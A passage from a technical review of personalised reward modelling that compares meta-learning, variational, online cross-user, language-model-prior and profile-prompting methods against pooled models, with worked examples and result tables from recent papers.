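| Each rater gives several labels, preferably more than d | The data can separate different tastes from inconsistent choices | With one label each, a divided population looks the same as an indifferent one |
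| The new user gives many more than d labels | The estimated weights are close to the true ones | The error stays near √(d/k), even with perfect features |
| The model is linear and responses are uniform on a sphere | An explicit rate for PAL | No proven rate for neural networks or real text |
| The set of users is finite and every best response wins by a margin | Total regret stays bounded | Near-ties can keep causing mistakes, and people outside the set have no guarantee |

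## The view that the model should learn how to adapt

A few choices rarely determine a new user's d weights on their own, but the model can also learn from the raters' data which weights are common, how widely people vary and how much a single choice reveals. On this view, training should prepare the model to make good use of a new user's first labels. It can do this by treating each rater in turn as a new user, adapting the model to some of the rater's labels, testing it on the others, and changing the shared parameters to improve the test result.

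### Two training objectives

Ordinary training chooses the shared parameters θ and each rater's weights wᵢ to minimise

L_train = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(θ, wᵢ; zᵢⱼ).

Each label helps to set the rater's weights and then counts towards the loss under those same weights. A new user's weights come from k labels, and the model must then predict other choices. To imitate this, we split each rater's labels into a support set Sᵢ of k labels and a query set Qᵢ. Write A(θ, Sᵢ) for the weights that adaptation produces from the support set. The objective becomes

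L_adapt = (1/N) Σᵢ (average over z in Qᵢ of ℓ(θ, A(θ, Sᵢ); z)).

Barreto and colleagues' repaired bound requires this kind of training, in which the raters' weights are not free parameters. If θ is fixed in advance and the raters come from the user distribution, L_adapt on average equals the new-user loss after k labels.

The objectives differ most clearly in where adaptation starts. Suppose detail is the only feature and most people give it a weight of about 1. David, a new user whose weight is exactly 1, compares two responses that differ by one point of detail, so he has a 73% chance of choosing the more detailed one. The model adapts by taking one step from a starting weight w₀. The step size is 0.5 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice he made. The model adds this to w₀ if he chose the more detailed response and subtracts it if he didn't.

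| Starting weight | Prediction after he chooses more detail | Prediction after he chooses less detail | Expected loss on his next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 76% | 65% | 0.59 |

The predictions are of how likely David is to choose the more detailed response next time. The lowest possible loss is 0.58. With one label, a good starting point gets close to this, while starting at zero does little better than chance. L_train is the same for both because it doesn't depend on the starting point. L_adapt is lower for the better starting point, so minimising it would find that one.

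### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues apply this idea in Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which builds on a 2017 technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. Their base reward functions are what this literature also calls reward features, and their main model has just two, computed from the embeddings of a ready-made reward model. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of raters and put 10% of each rater's labels in the support set and 90% in the query set.
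2. Give every rater the same starting weights w₀. In the inner update, take one step from w₀ that reduces the rater's loss on the support set.
3. Calculate the rater's loss on the query set with the new weights.
4. In the outer update, change w₀ and the base functions to reduce the query losses. The calculation takes into account how a change in w₀ would have altered the result of the inner update.

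For a new user, only the inner update remains. The base functions stay fixed, and the user's labels move the weights away from w₀.

The outer update gives more weight to raters whose query loss Lᵢ is high. It multiplies each loss by

1 / (1 + e^−((Lᵢ − τ)/γ)),

where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the batch from the easier half, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weight changes around it. With a threshold of 0.7, a rater with a loss of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.60 and one with a loss of 0.5 gets 0.40.

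Cai and colleagues repeated their tests on 20 random divisions of the users. The table gives average accuracy on new users for three methods that use embeddings from the same reward model:

| Data | Labels per rater (n) | Labels per new user (k) | Pooled | LoRe | MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | from about 3 conversations | from about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 100 | 50 | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
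| Reddit TL;DR | 150 | 50 | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

With embeddings from a newer reward model, MRM reached 65.2%, 69.6% and 69.8%, but the researchers did not use these embeddings with the pooled model or LoRe. MRM stayed ahead at every number of labels per new user that they tested, and it improved as they added labels.

The gains over the pooled model are only 0.7 to 1.3 points, and personal weights may not be responsible for most of them. With a single base function, a positive weight can only stretch or shrink the reward, so everybody gets the same ranking of responses. Yet Cai and colleagues found only a slight improvement from one base function to two, and no noticeable improvement from adding more. The inner update on PRISM is also a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, so it may hardly change the weights. Meta-learning clearly helped, since accuracy on new PRISM users fell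 to 63.1% when the researchers trained each user's weights independently. But it may have helped mainly by producing better shared functions and a better default. Testing each user with another person's adapted weights would show how much the personal weights contribute.

Giving extra weight to raters who are hard to fit made little difference. Without it, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 64.5%, and accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth fell from 37.9% to 37.2%. Accuracy in that tenth could be low by chance rather than because those users have unusual tastes. If every prediction had a 65% chance of being right and each user had nine test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. Training may therefore be emphasising raters whose few labels happen to be inconsistent. This could explain why concentrating on the hardest 10% of each batch, instead of the hardest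 half, gave worse results even for the worst-predicted users.

### Why the first labels call for a distribution

MRM turns a user's labels into one set of weights, however few labels there are. The alternative is to keep a probability distribution over the weights and average the predictions. Suppose 70% of people prefer long answers, 30% prefer short ones, and everyone follows their preference nine times in ten. A new user chooses a short answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person prefers short answers is

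(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

The chance of another short choice is then 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1, or 74%. A model that considers only the more likely type would predict 90%.

| Short answers chosen so far | Loss if the model commits to one type | Loss if it averages over both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

After one label, committing to a guess about the user brings the expected loss back to chance level, even though the guess is probably right. The rare mistakes add a lot to the loss because the model makes them with 90% confidence. After two consistent labels, the other type is so unlikely that averaging makes little difference. Real tastes have more dimensions and more noise, so averaging can help for longer than in this example, but its benefit shrinks as evidence accumulates.

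Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, brought this idea to personalised reward models. Its encoder network turns a user's labels into a normal distribution over user codes, and the reward model uses a code drawn from it. Training maximises

average log-probability of the rater's choices − β × KL(user's distribution ‖ prior).

The prior is the same standard normal distribution for every user. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a user's distribution has moved from the prior, and β sets the penalty for moving. If the labels reveal little about a person, the distribution should stay broad. Poddar and colleagues also used the distribution's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show a new user, which reduced the number needed.

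The penalty can also remove the personalisation. If every user's distribution equals the prior, the penalty is zero, and a powerful reward model may still fit the choices fairly well from the text alone. The code then carries no information about the user, and the model is in effect pooled. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure, called posterior collapse, in VPL. VPL's codes could separate two kinds of user on a simple dataset about pets, but all the users' codes merged into one cluster on a version of UltraFeedback with two or four kinds.

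Their diagnostic test swaps the chosen and rejected response in each of a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user with opposite tastes. In a working model, the mean of the code changed sign while the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed model, neither changed. Kim and Kim therefore add a penalty during training that pushes the real and imaginary users' means in opposite directions, and report less collapse and better predictions.

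Some tests of VPL also leave out its main advantage. The re-implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) sets the variance to zero during evaluation, so the model predicts from a single code, however uncertain that code is.

### Variational Reward Factorization

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the 2026 method of Lee and colleagues, combines distributions with shared reward features. During training, it infers a rater's distribution from one set of labels and predicts a separate set, as in the support and query sets of L_adapt. The encoder converts each label into a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. It then combines them so that

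1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k².

Four labels with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.25. Labels with a smaller variance have more influence on the combined mean. The closer the result is to one of VRF's 8 or 12 shared preference styles, the more weight that style gets. The styles replace VPL's standard normal prior, so the penalty pulls uncertain estimates of users towards patterns found among the raters.

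The predicted probability also depends on how much the difference in reward varies between styles. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.75 on a style whose reward is 2 higher for A than for B, and 0.25 on a style whose reward is 2 lower. The average difference in reward is 1, which would normally give a 73% chance of choosing A. The variance of the difference is 3, and VRF divides the average by √(1 + 3π/8), which lowers the prediction to 66%. The correction is the same whether the user really has mixed tastes or has too few labels to identify their style, so a hundred labels confirming the same mixture would not change it.

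The results on simulated PersonalLLM users support training a common rule for adaptation. With the most diverse users, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Seen users (45 labels each) | New users (9 labels each) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF fits unrestricted weights to each user's labels, and its accuracy was 13 points lower on new users than on users seen in training. VRF lost only half a point, even with a fifth as many labels from new users. LoRe also fits each user's weights separately, but its accuracy gap is small, perhaps because it restricts the weights to mixtures.

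VRF was only one to two points more accurate than the pooled model for new users on the human choices in PRISM and the larger TL;DR setting. Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on new PRISM users with one, three, five, seven and nine labels. VRF was the most accurate at every number, and its lead over PAL was largest with one label, at 1.9 points. One would expect this if information about other people matters most when a new user has given few labels. VPL did worse than the pooled model for new users on all three datasets, so representing users as distributions is not enough by itself.

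The results look worse on log loss than on accuracy. Averaged over seen and new PRISM users, log loss was 0.686 for the pooled model, barely better than chance, and 0.635 for VRF. On TL;DR with 150 labels per rater, it was 0.728 for the pooled model and 0.720 for VRF. Both models picked the right response more often than not on TL;DR, but they were so overconfident that predicting 50% every time would have given a lower loss.

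### Learning from earlier users' sessions

MRM and VRF learn to adapt from a fixed set of raters. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) introduces CODuel, which starts with no preference data and learns from each user in turn. In the paper's tutoring test, a student asks 24 questions. For each question, the system chooses two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, and the student picks the better answer.

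CODuel gives each student seven weights, one for each style and one for a score from another model that rates how well each style suits the question. After a session ends, CODuel refits a mixture of normal distributions to all the finished sessions and uses it as the prior for the next student. One part of the mixture is a broad distribution for students unlike any so far. After n sessions, its share is at least 20/(20 + n), which is half after 20 sessions and 10% after 180.

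After each choice in a session, CODuel updates the estimated weights within every part of the mixture prior and gives more probability to the parts that predicted the choice well. It then selects two styles by weighing the expected quality of the answers against how informative the student's choice would be for later questions.

A safeguard called the evidence gate compares this procedure with a second learner, which starts every student from the same broad prior. The mixture controls the choice of styles only if it has predicted the choices of students who have finished better than the second learner has. The gate prevents the mixture from taking control for at least the first eight sessions.

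OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna simulates the students by reading a student's profile and choosing between the answers. On 204 comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 74% and 73% of the time, while they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. Puech and colleagues tested three groups of 350 arrivals, with topics and students that they had not used to design the method. The first group draws on eight new profiles, the second has 350 different combinations of seven traits, and the third adds two personal quirks to each student.

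They measure regret, which adds up how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's best option. Since the system must show two different styles, they subtract the regret of always showing the best two. The table gives the percentage of the remaining regret that each method removes, compared with choosing styles at random:

| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
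|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel without learning across students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best of the other methods compared | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel's advantage over the version that learned about each student alone grew as more students arrived. CODuel had 14% to 16% less excess regret in the first quarter of arrivals and 27% to 31% less in the last.

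The mixture was unnecessary, since a single normal distribution worked equally well during development as long as CODuel learned its spread. A single narrow distribution raised excess regret by 16%. Two other methods, which learned only the population's average weights, did worse on the eight profiles than the version with no learning across students. A shared starting point may therefore do harm if the model relies on it too strongly, though the comparison is not exact because these two methods also select styles differently.

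Puech and colleagues also tested what happens when there is nothing to learn from other people. In a numerical simulation, they drew users' preferences with no shared structure. Without the gate, CODuel had 13% more excess regret than learning about each user individually, because it applied accidental patterns from earlier users to later ones. With the gate, its excess regret was within 1% of individual learning. In a second control, they shuffled the teaching styles separately for each simulated student, and CODuel again matched individual learning. In this control, removing the gate did no significant harm.

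These controls show that the gate can prevent one kind of harm, but the main results still depend on how the researchers built the simulated students. In two of the groups, every student combines values of the same seven traits, which gives CODuel shared structure to find, and real students may have less in common. Even among the simulated students, the benefit varied between profiles, and the method has no mathematical guarantee against harmful transfer.

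### When users pull the starting point in opposite directions

A single starting point works poorly when groups of people have opposite preferences. Suppose half of the raters have a weight of 1 for detail and half have −1. An update that helps one half harms the other, so the updates cancel and the best compromise is zero, the same as having no learned starting point. Two starting points would suit the raters better, but the system must then decide which one to give a new user.

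*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) addresses such conflicts with Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO). APO trains an aligner, a model that adjusts another language model's responses. Each user states how much they care about objectives such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. APO multiplies the current loss on each objective by the user's priority for it, then groups users whose objectives rank in the same order by this product. It subdivides the groups according to how the balance between objectives needs to change.

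Each group has its own learned starting point. The updates also have to handle conflicts between one person's preferences, since a more helpful answer may be less truthful. APO may allow some objectives to get worse, but it is not meant to worsen the one furthest from the user's wishes. A second stage practises adaptation on small samples and improves the starting point, much as MRM does.

After adaptation with 20 examples, APO's average score on UltraFeedback was 0.79 with one language model and 0.67 with another, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for the best alternative. In a separate comparison, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.70 when Yang and colleagues replaced their grouping with one based directly on stated priorities. These experiments don't show how much having several starting points helps, because they don't compare several with one while keeping everything else the same. The users are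 also easier to group than most people would be, because they provide explicit priorities, whereas a new user of a reward model may have made only one or two choices.

### How far raters can stand in for new users

All these methods assume that adapting to a new user will be like adapting to the raters. If new users differ from the raters, practice can make the first predictions worse. Suppose the starting weight of 1 came from raters who like detail, but a new user has a weight of −1. After one label, that user's expected loss is 0.95, compared with 0.67 if the weight had started at zero. More labels can correct the error, but the method was supposed to need only a few. APO's guarantee has the same limitation, because its bound for a new user grows with the difference between that user's priorities and the group's.

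CODuel reduces this problem by learning from people who use the same service, rather than from separately recruited raters. It still assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that the mix of people does not change. The gate checks predictions for finished sessions, so it could react to a sudden change only after some users had received worse answers.

The number of raters also limits how well a model can learn to adapt. Training can split one person's 100 labels into support and query sets in a huge number of ways, but every split shows adaptation to the same person. Minimising L_adapt therefore does not remove the limit that Maurer and colleagues' bound sets on learning from few raters. On TL;DR, MRM had only 20 raters from whom to learn how tastes vary, however often it divided their labels.

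Training should also match the conditions of use. On TL;DR with 100 labels per rater, MRM learned to adapt from support sets of ten labels but then adapted to new users with 50. The starting point that is best after ten labels may not be best after one or 50. Varying the number of labels during training would prepare the model for all three cases, but it would still learn from the same people. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which also treats reward modelling as meta-learning, adds more users by training on the preferences of synthetic ones.

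## The view that a language model already knows enough about people

Language models are pretrained on text written by millions of people, including their reviews, complaints and advice to each other. On this view, the models have already learned most of what a large sample of raters could teach them, so a developer needs few human labels or none.

Developers can use this knowledge in three ways. They can generate synthetic users and train on the choices those users make. They can also have a language model estimate what a person probably prefers, then use that estimate as a prior and update it with the person's own choices. The simplest method is to put a written profile of the person in the prompt and do no further training.

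### Training on synthetic users

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation) uses the same weights for every user and personalises through the prompt, which contains a few comparisons with the user's choices, followed by a new question. Training raises the probability of the response this user prefers and lowers that of the other. To adapt the model to a new user, the developer only has to put that person's labels in the prompt. Most tests use up to eight labels, which can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user. In an optional extra step, the model writes a description of the user, then answers with that description in the prompt.

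The training data come from three synthetic datasets that together contain over a million preferences. The most general one, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas, each starting from an age, a gender and a location. A language model picks the response that a persona would prefer, and the researchers discard the comparison if swapping the order of the responses changes the model's choice.

They consider two properties of the data crucial for transfer to real people. One is diversity, an idea they borrow from robotics, where engineers train robots in many randomised simulations so that the real world falls within the range already covered. Diversity matters here because a choice between two nearly identical answers gives little information about taste. Repeated answers from one small model had an average similarity of 0.94 out of 1. Asking for different viewpoints first, and using several models, reduced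 this to 0.71.

The other property is self-consistency. A persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Its early choices then don't help predict later ones, so the model gains nothing by learning from them. When a persona left a choice open, GPT-4o picked a side at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time. This reduced the entropy of the labels, a measure of their randomness, from 0.64 to 0.13. An even coin toss has an entropy of 0.69, so the drop is about the same as going from a 66 to 34 split to a 97 to 3 split.

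The argument for diverse and consistent training data is sound, but the researchers did not train models on less diverse or less consistent data to see how much worse those models would do with real people.

On Roleplay, GPT-4o judged which of two answers suited a persona better. The table gives each method's win rate against the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, on held-out questions from synthetic users:

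| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model with the user's labels in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Pooled training on the synthetic preferences | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Base model with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

The win rate averaged 87% across the three datasets. The written description worked almost as well as the true persona, though GPT-4o had also helped create the personas it was judging for.

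The human study recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and these choices became the labels. Participants then compared a personalised answer with a standard one for 11 new questions. The researchers matched the answers in length, format and number of viewpoints so that participants would not just favour longer or tidier text. FSPO won 68.2% of the comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the synthetic data, or about 70% overall.

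Synthetic training therefore produced answers that real people liked better. But the study did not include the pooled model, which beat the base model 72.4% of the time with synthetic users. A general improvement of that size could explain the whole result. As with PReF, giving some participants answers meant for someone else would have tested this. The researchers had already generated answers for every possible set of choices.

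They also report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, far above the 61.7% for pooled training and the 65% that Cai and colleagues reached, but they do not explain how they divided the data. The division matters because four rated responses to one prompt give six comparisons, and if some are used as labels and others as test questions, the labels can give away the answers.

### Asking for a prior

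In *Agentic-Priors* (October 2026), Arcanjo, Li and Stein use a language model only to set the starting point. They study journeys and purchases instead of chatbot answers. Their choice model gives each option a utility, which is a weighted sum of attributes such as price and travel time. With two options, it becomes the familiar Bradley-Terry formula.

A language model has no basis for guessing these weights directly because utility has no natural unit, so the researchers ask it for amounts of money instead. They describe a Swiss traveller by details such as age, income and the purpose of the trip, and ask how many francs this person would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, a minute is worth half a franc, and a train that takes 20 minutes less but costs ten francs more is equally attractive.

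The answers set the average of a normal distribution over the person's weights. The researchers set its spread themselves and use the same value throughout. Each choice the person makes then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

They compare this prior with two others. An uninformed prior has the same spread but an average of zero for every weight. A hierarchical Bayesian model learns the average, the spread and the way tastes go together from the choices of other people, between 284 and 1,204 of them depending on the dataset. The table shows accuracy for 100 new users per dataset before they had made any choices:

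| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Hierarchical model | People's data the prior is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 |
| New cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 |
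| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 |

The language model's prior improved accuracy by 5 to 40 points over an uninformed prior. The two largest gains, on the travel datasets, somewhat overstate its benefit because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing there.

The last column comes from fitting the hierarchical model to larger and larger surveys until its log loss fell below that of the language model's prior. By this measure, the prior was worth the data of about 6 to 40 people, so the language model replaced a small pilot survey rather than a large sample of raters. Measured by accuracy, the prior was worth at most about six people on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65, with a plausible range of 19 to 432. Each Swiss traveller in the survey made nine choices, so ten travellers supplied only 90 labels.

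Most of the model's contribution also did not depend on details about the user. When Arcanjo and colleagues left those details out, accuracy fell by 15 points on London trips, 8 on beer and 7 on Swiss travel. It rose by one to four points on the other four datasets, although only the rise for credit cards was statistically significant. The model had useful general knowledge, for example that travellers value time, but could not reliably predict how one car buyer differed from another.

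The advantage over an uninformed prior also shrank as people made choices. On three datasets, a single choice eliminated the lead in accuracy. Still, updating an explicit prior worked better than putting the person's choices in a prompt and asking the same language model for a prediction. Direct prompting was up to 18 points less accurate before the person had made any choices, and was never significantly better.

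The main language model, Qwen3-32B, is small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers turned off its reasoning. A leading model might make better estimates. But most of the other models they tried, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, had similar accuracy, so size made little difference within that range.

Applying the method to reward models would be harder. A language model can estimate what an hour is worth to a traveller, but a developer can't ask it about the features of a trained reward model in the same way, because those features have no names. The developer would need features with a clear meaning, such as length or warmth, or some way to translate between those and the learned features.

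### Profiles and rubrics

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, tried several kinds of profile in prompts to o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, on a sample of the PRISM data:

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The user's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographic details | 63.3% |
| A persona inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| The user's instructions on how an AI should respond | 64.2% |
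| Inferred persona, instructions and ratings of what matters | 66.2% |

These gains are small, but prompting did better here than it did with the 2024 models that Barreto and colleagues tested. Those models stayed near chance. Information about what people said they wanted from an AI helped slightly more than information about who they were.

P-GenRM goes further by training a reward model to write the user's profile itself. The model reads three of the user's past choices and the current prompt, writes a persona and a rubric of weighted criteria, and then scores each response against the rubric. The rubric changes with the prompt. In one example, the rubric for a user's music request gives the most weight to specific, useful suggestions. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the rubric adds a criterion for exploring several viewpoints.

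Training starts with example evaluations written by o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for picking the right response and for covering the user's stated preferences, which are hidden from it. A final stage adds harder comparisons.

The method also borrows from similar users. It groups the written personas into 50 clusters, finds the people closest to a new user within the nearest cluster, and scores the responses as each of them would. The final score adds the average of the user's own evaluations to the average of the similar users' evaluations, so both count equally. The table gives accuracy for models built on Llama 3.1 8B:

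| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| One evaluation for the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 for the user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 for the user, 8 for similar users | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 for the user, 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 8 for similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from repeating the evaluation and averaging the results. With 16 evaluations in total, giving half of them to similar users added about one point, within the margin of error. Using similar users alone was 5.6 points worse than the pooled model on PRISM. The closest people in the data were a poor substitute for the user's own choices, which the system needs anyway to find similar people.

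The number of labels mattered more. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one label per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth label made no difference. With one or two labels, the pooled model would have been better.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on unseen users from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from the website Stack Exchange. They gave it three past interactions per user and compared its ranking of six language models with a reference ranking in each of three subject areas. The average correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. With only six models to rank, that lead equals the effect of the smallest possible change in one of the three rankings. A ranking of models across many users is also weak evidence of whether a reward model can predict what one person prefers.

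### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a profile helps. It also starts from LaMP-QA, where people explain at length what they need from an answer, and each explanation has been turned into a rubric. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response that follows the rubric and another that avoids it. This gave 2,830 comparisons, each from a different user. The reward models receive the question but not the explanation.

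Human reviewers rated both kinds of response highly for general quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the responses that followed the rubric averaged about 4.9 for helpfulness, and the others averaged about 4.4. For how well they met the rubric, the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5.

Without any profile, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 72% to 76% accurate, depending on the subject. This is well above chance because personal needs overlap with what most people would want, and the small difference in general quality may also help. Given the correct rubric, the same model was 98% to 99% accurate, so current models can apply a person's criteria when those criteria are provided.

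It was much harder to infer the criteria from a profile, which consisted of up to ten of the user's earlier questions and explanations. Adding the profile to the prompt made ready-made reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a separate planner that turns a profile and a question into a rubric. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile. But the planner learned from other users' rubrics in the LaMP-QA training data, which contain about 24,000 questions. Its success therefore doesn't show that pretraining makes data from many people unnecessary.

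The researchers also trained five kinds of reward model with and without a written summary of the user. With Llama 3.1 8B, the summary improved accuracy in 12 of 15 tests. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it helped in only 5 of 15. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model without the summary had the highest accuracy in each subject, at 69% to 71%. However, that model still received some other context about the user, so the comparison is imperfect.

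The gap of more than 20 points between the best model and the model given the correct rubric probably overstates what a better profile could achieve. The rubric describes what someone needs from one particular answer, and their earlier questions may not reveal it. A person who has always asked about films can have a problem with their supervisor today. Asking them a question might help more than studying their history.

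### When the average or the spread is wrong

All three methods assume that the language model accurately represents the people it will serve, both in what they typically prefer and in how far individuals differ from that.

If the average is wrong, the first predictions suit a different kind of person. On the Chinese car data, the prior from *Agentic-Priors* had a log loss of 1.15, compared with 1.10 for the uninformed prior. The difference is not statistically significant, but the language model had a clear advantage on the same survey in the United States. An older model, Gemma 3 12B, produced implausibly large amounts of money for the Swiss travellers. Its accuracy was only five points below Qwen3-32B's, but its predictions were so overconfident that its log loss was 1.95, far worse than the uninformed prior's 1.09.

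A new user's choices can correct a wrong average, provided the prior allows for enough variation between users. Suppose the prior's average weight for detail is 1, but a new user's weight is −1. When one response scores a point higher on detail, this user picks it 27% of the time. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about four labels on average to bring the estimated weight down to zero. If the standard deviation is 16 times smaller, it takes about 1,100, because the number of labels needed grows with the square of that factor.

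The factor of 16 is realistic. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each of its estimates for the Swiss travellers. They had to widen these ranges by a factor of about 16 before the prior learned as quickly as the one with their own fixed spread. A narrow prior can predict well for a new user but improve little as that user makes choices. With the original ranges, accuracy before any choices was 66.5%, compared with 62.5% with the fixed spread, but after six choices log loss had fallen only from 0.88 to 0.84, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.62 with the fixed spread.

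Too wide a spread is also harmful. When the researchers made the ranges 64 times wider, accuracy before any choices dropped to 42.3%, and most of the benefit of the language model's estimates disappeared.

To separate the two kinds of error, they replaced the fixed spread with the one that the hierarchical model had learned from real people. This changed the accuracy of the first predictions by at most two points, so the remaining gap at that stage came from the average. After 11 choices about credit cards, however, accuracy was 77.5% with the learned spread and 70.9% with the fixed one. The learned spread also captures which tastes go together, so one choice can improve the estimates of several weights.

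Language models show the same overconfidence when they predict answers to opinion surveys. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures how many real respondents a model's predictions can replace. The raw answer probabilities of three models were worth 1.8, 3.9 and 1.3 respondents, while assuming that every answer is equally common was worth 4.4.

Predicting the majority's answer for everyone can raise accuracy for individuals, but it removes all disagreement from the simulated population. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that prompt changes that improve individual predictions can worsen the match with the real distribution of answers.

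Training on synthetic users puts these errors into the shared parameters, where a new user's labels cannot correct them. If every synthetic user likes warm answers, the model gets no practice in recognising someone who doesn't. The random choices in *FSPO* guard against this uniformity, but they can create the opposite error. When a persona leaves a question open, choosing at random puts about half of these personas on each side, even if nearly all real people agree. The model then learns to wait for evidence of preferences it could safely have assumed. Comparing synthetic users with real ones would reveal either error. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that simulated participants were a poor match for the people they represented.

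## The view that one model trained on many people is enough

The simplest way to serve new users is to give them all the same pooled model. It has no user weights to estimate, so it works from the first message and needs no feedback. Sceptics of personalisation can accept that tastes differ and still think the differences are too small, or take too many labels to learn, for separate predictions to be worthwhile.

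### When ignoring differences gives better predictions

A single model trained on many people's labels is biased for anyone whose tastes differ from the average, and more labels don't remove that bias. Weights fitted to one person's labels avoid this bias, but they vary a lot by chance when there are few labels.

Suppose detail is the only feature, the average weight is 1, and people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model gives everyone a weight of 1, its average squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. A new user's weight can instead be estimated from k comparisons between responses that differ by one point of detail. If p is the probability that the user prefers the more detailed response, each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the information about the weight. When p is 73%, this is 0.197, so the squared error is roughly 1/(0.197k), or 5.1/k. The personal estimate becomes more accurate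 than the average after about 20 comparisons. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it takes about 127.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove that when losses are smooth and strongly convex, the optimal method in federated learning depends on whether clients differ by more than a certain threshold. Below the threshold, a single pooled model is minimax optimal, which roughly means that no method can guarantee a much lower worst-case loss. Above it, the optimal method is to train on each client's data separately.

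If we know how widely people vary, we can still improve on both the average and the personal estimate by combining them, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. With k labels from the user, the squared error is then 1/(1/0.25 + k/5.1). For ten labels this is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the average and 0.51 for the personal estimate. Combining them can at most halve the smaller of the two errors, so the improvement doesn't affect a theorem that ignores constant factors. The bias-variance argument is therefore strong against fitting a new user's weights from scratch, but weaker against methods that start from the average and move away from it cautiously.

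### What the prompt already reveals

A pooled model can also adapt its answers to the prompt, and people with different tastes often ask about different things. Suppose half of all people prefer detailed answers, half prefer concise ones, and everyone follows their preference nine times in ten. If nine out of ten cooking questions come from people who prefer detail, a model that always predicts the detailed answer for those questions will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the time. It could reach 90% if it knew each person's preference, and would be at 50% if it knew neither the preference nor the topic. The prompt alone therefore provides most of the accuracy gained by knowing the person, although the predictions are worse than guessing for the few cooks who prefer concise answers.

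Many prompts also leave little to personalise. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts and preferences from real users' conversations and paired them with new prompts. Three human annotators thought only about 20% of these details should affect the answer, whereas five language models selected 40% to 60%. Even when the models received only the details most annotators considered relevant, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. The annotators were not the users themselves, though, and may have missed things the users would have appreciated.

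### The PRISM-X experiment

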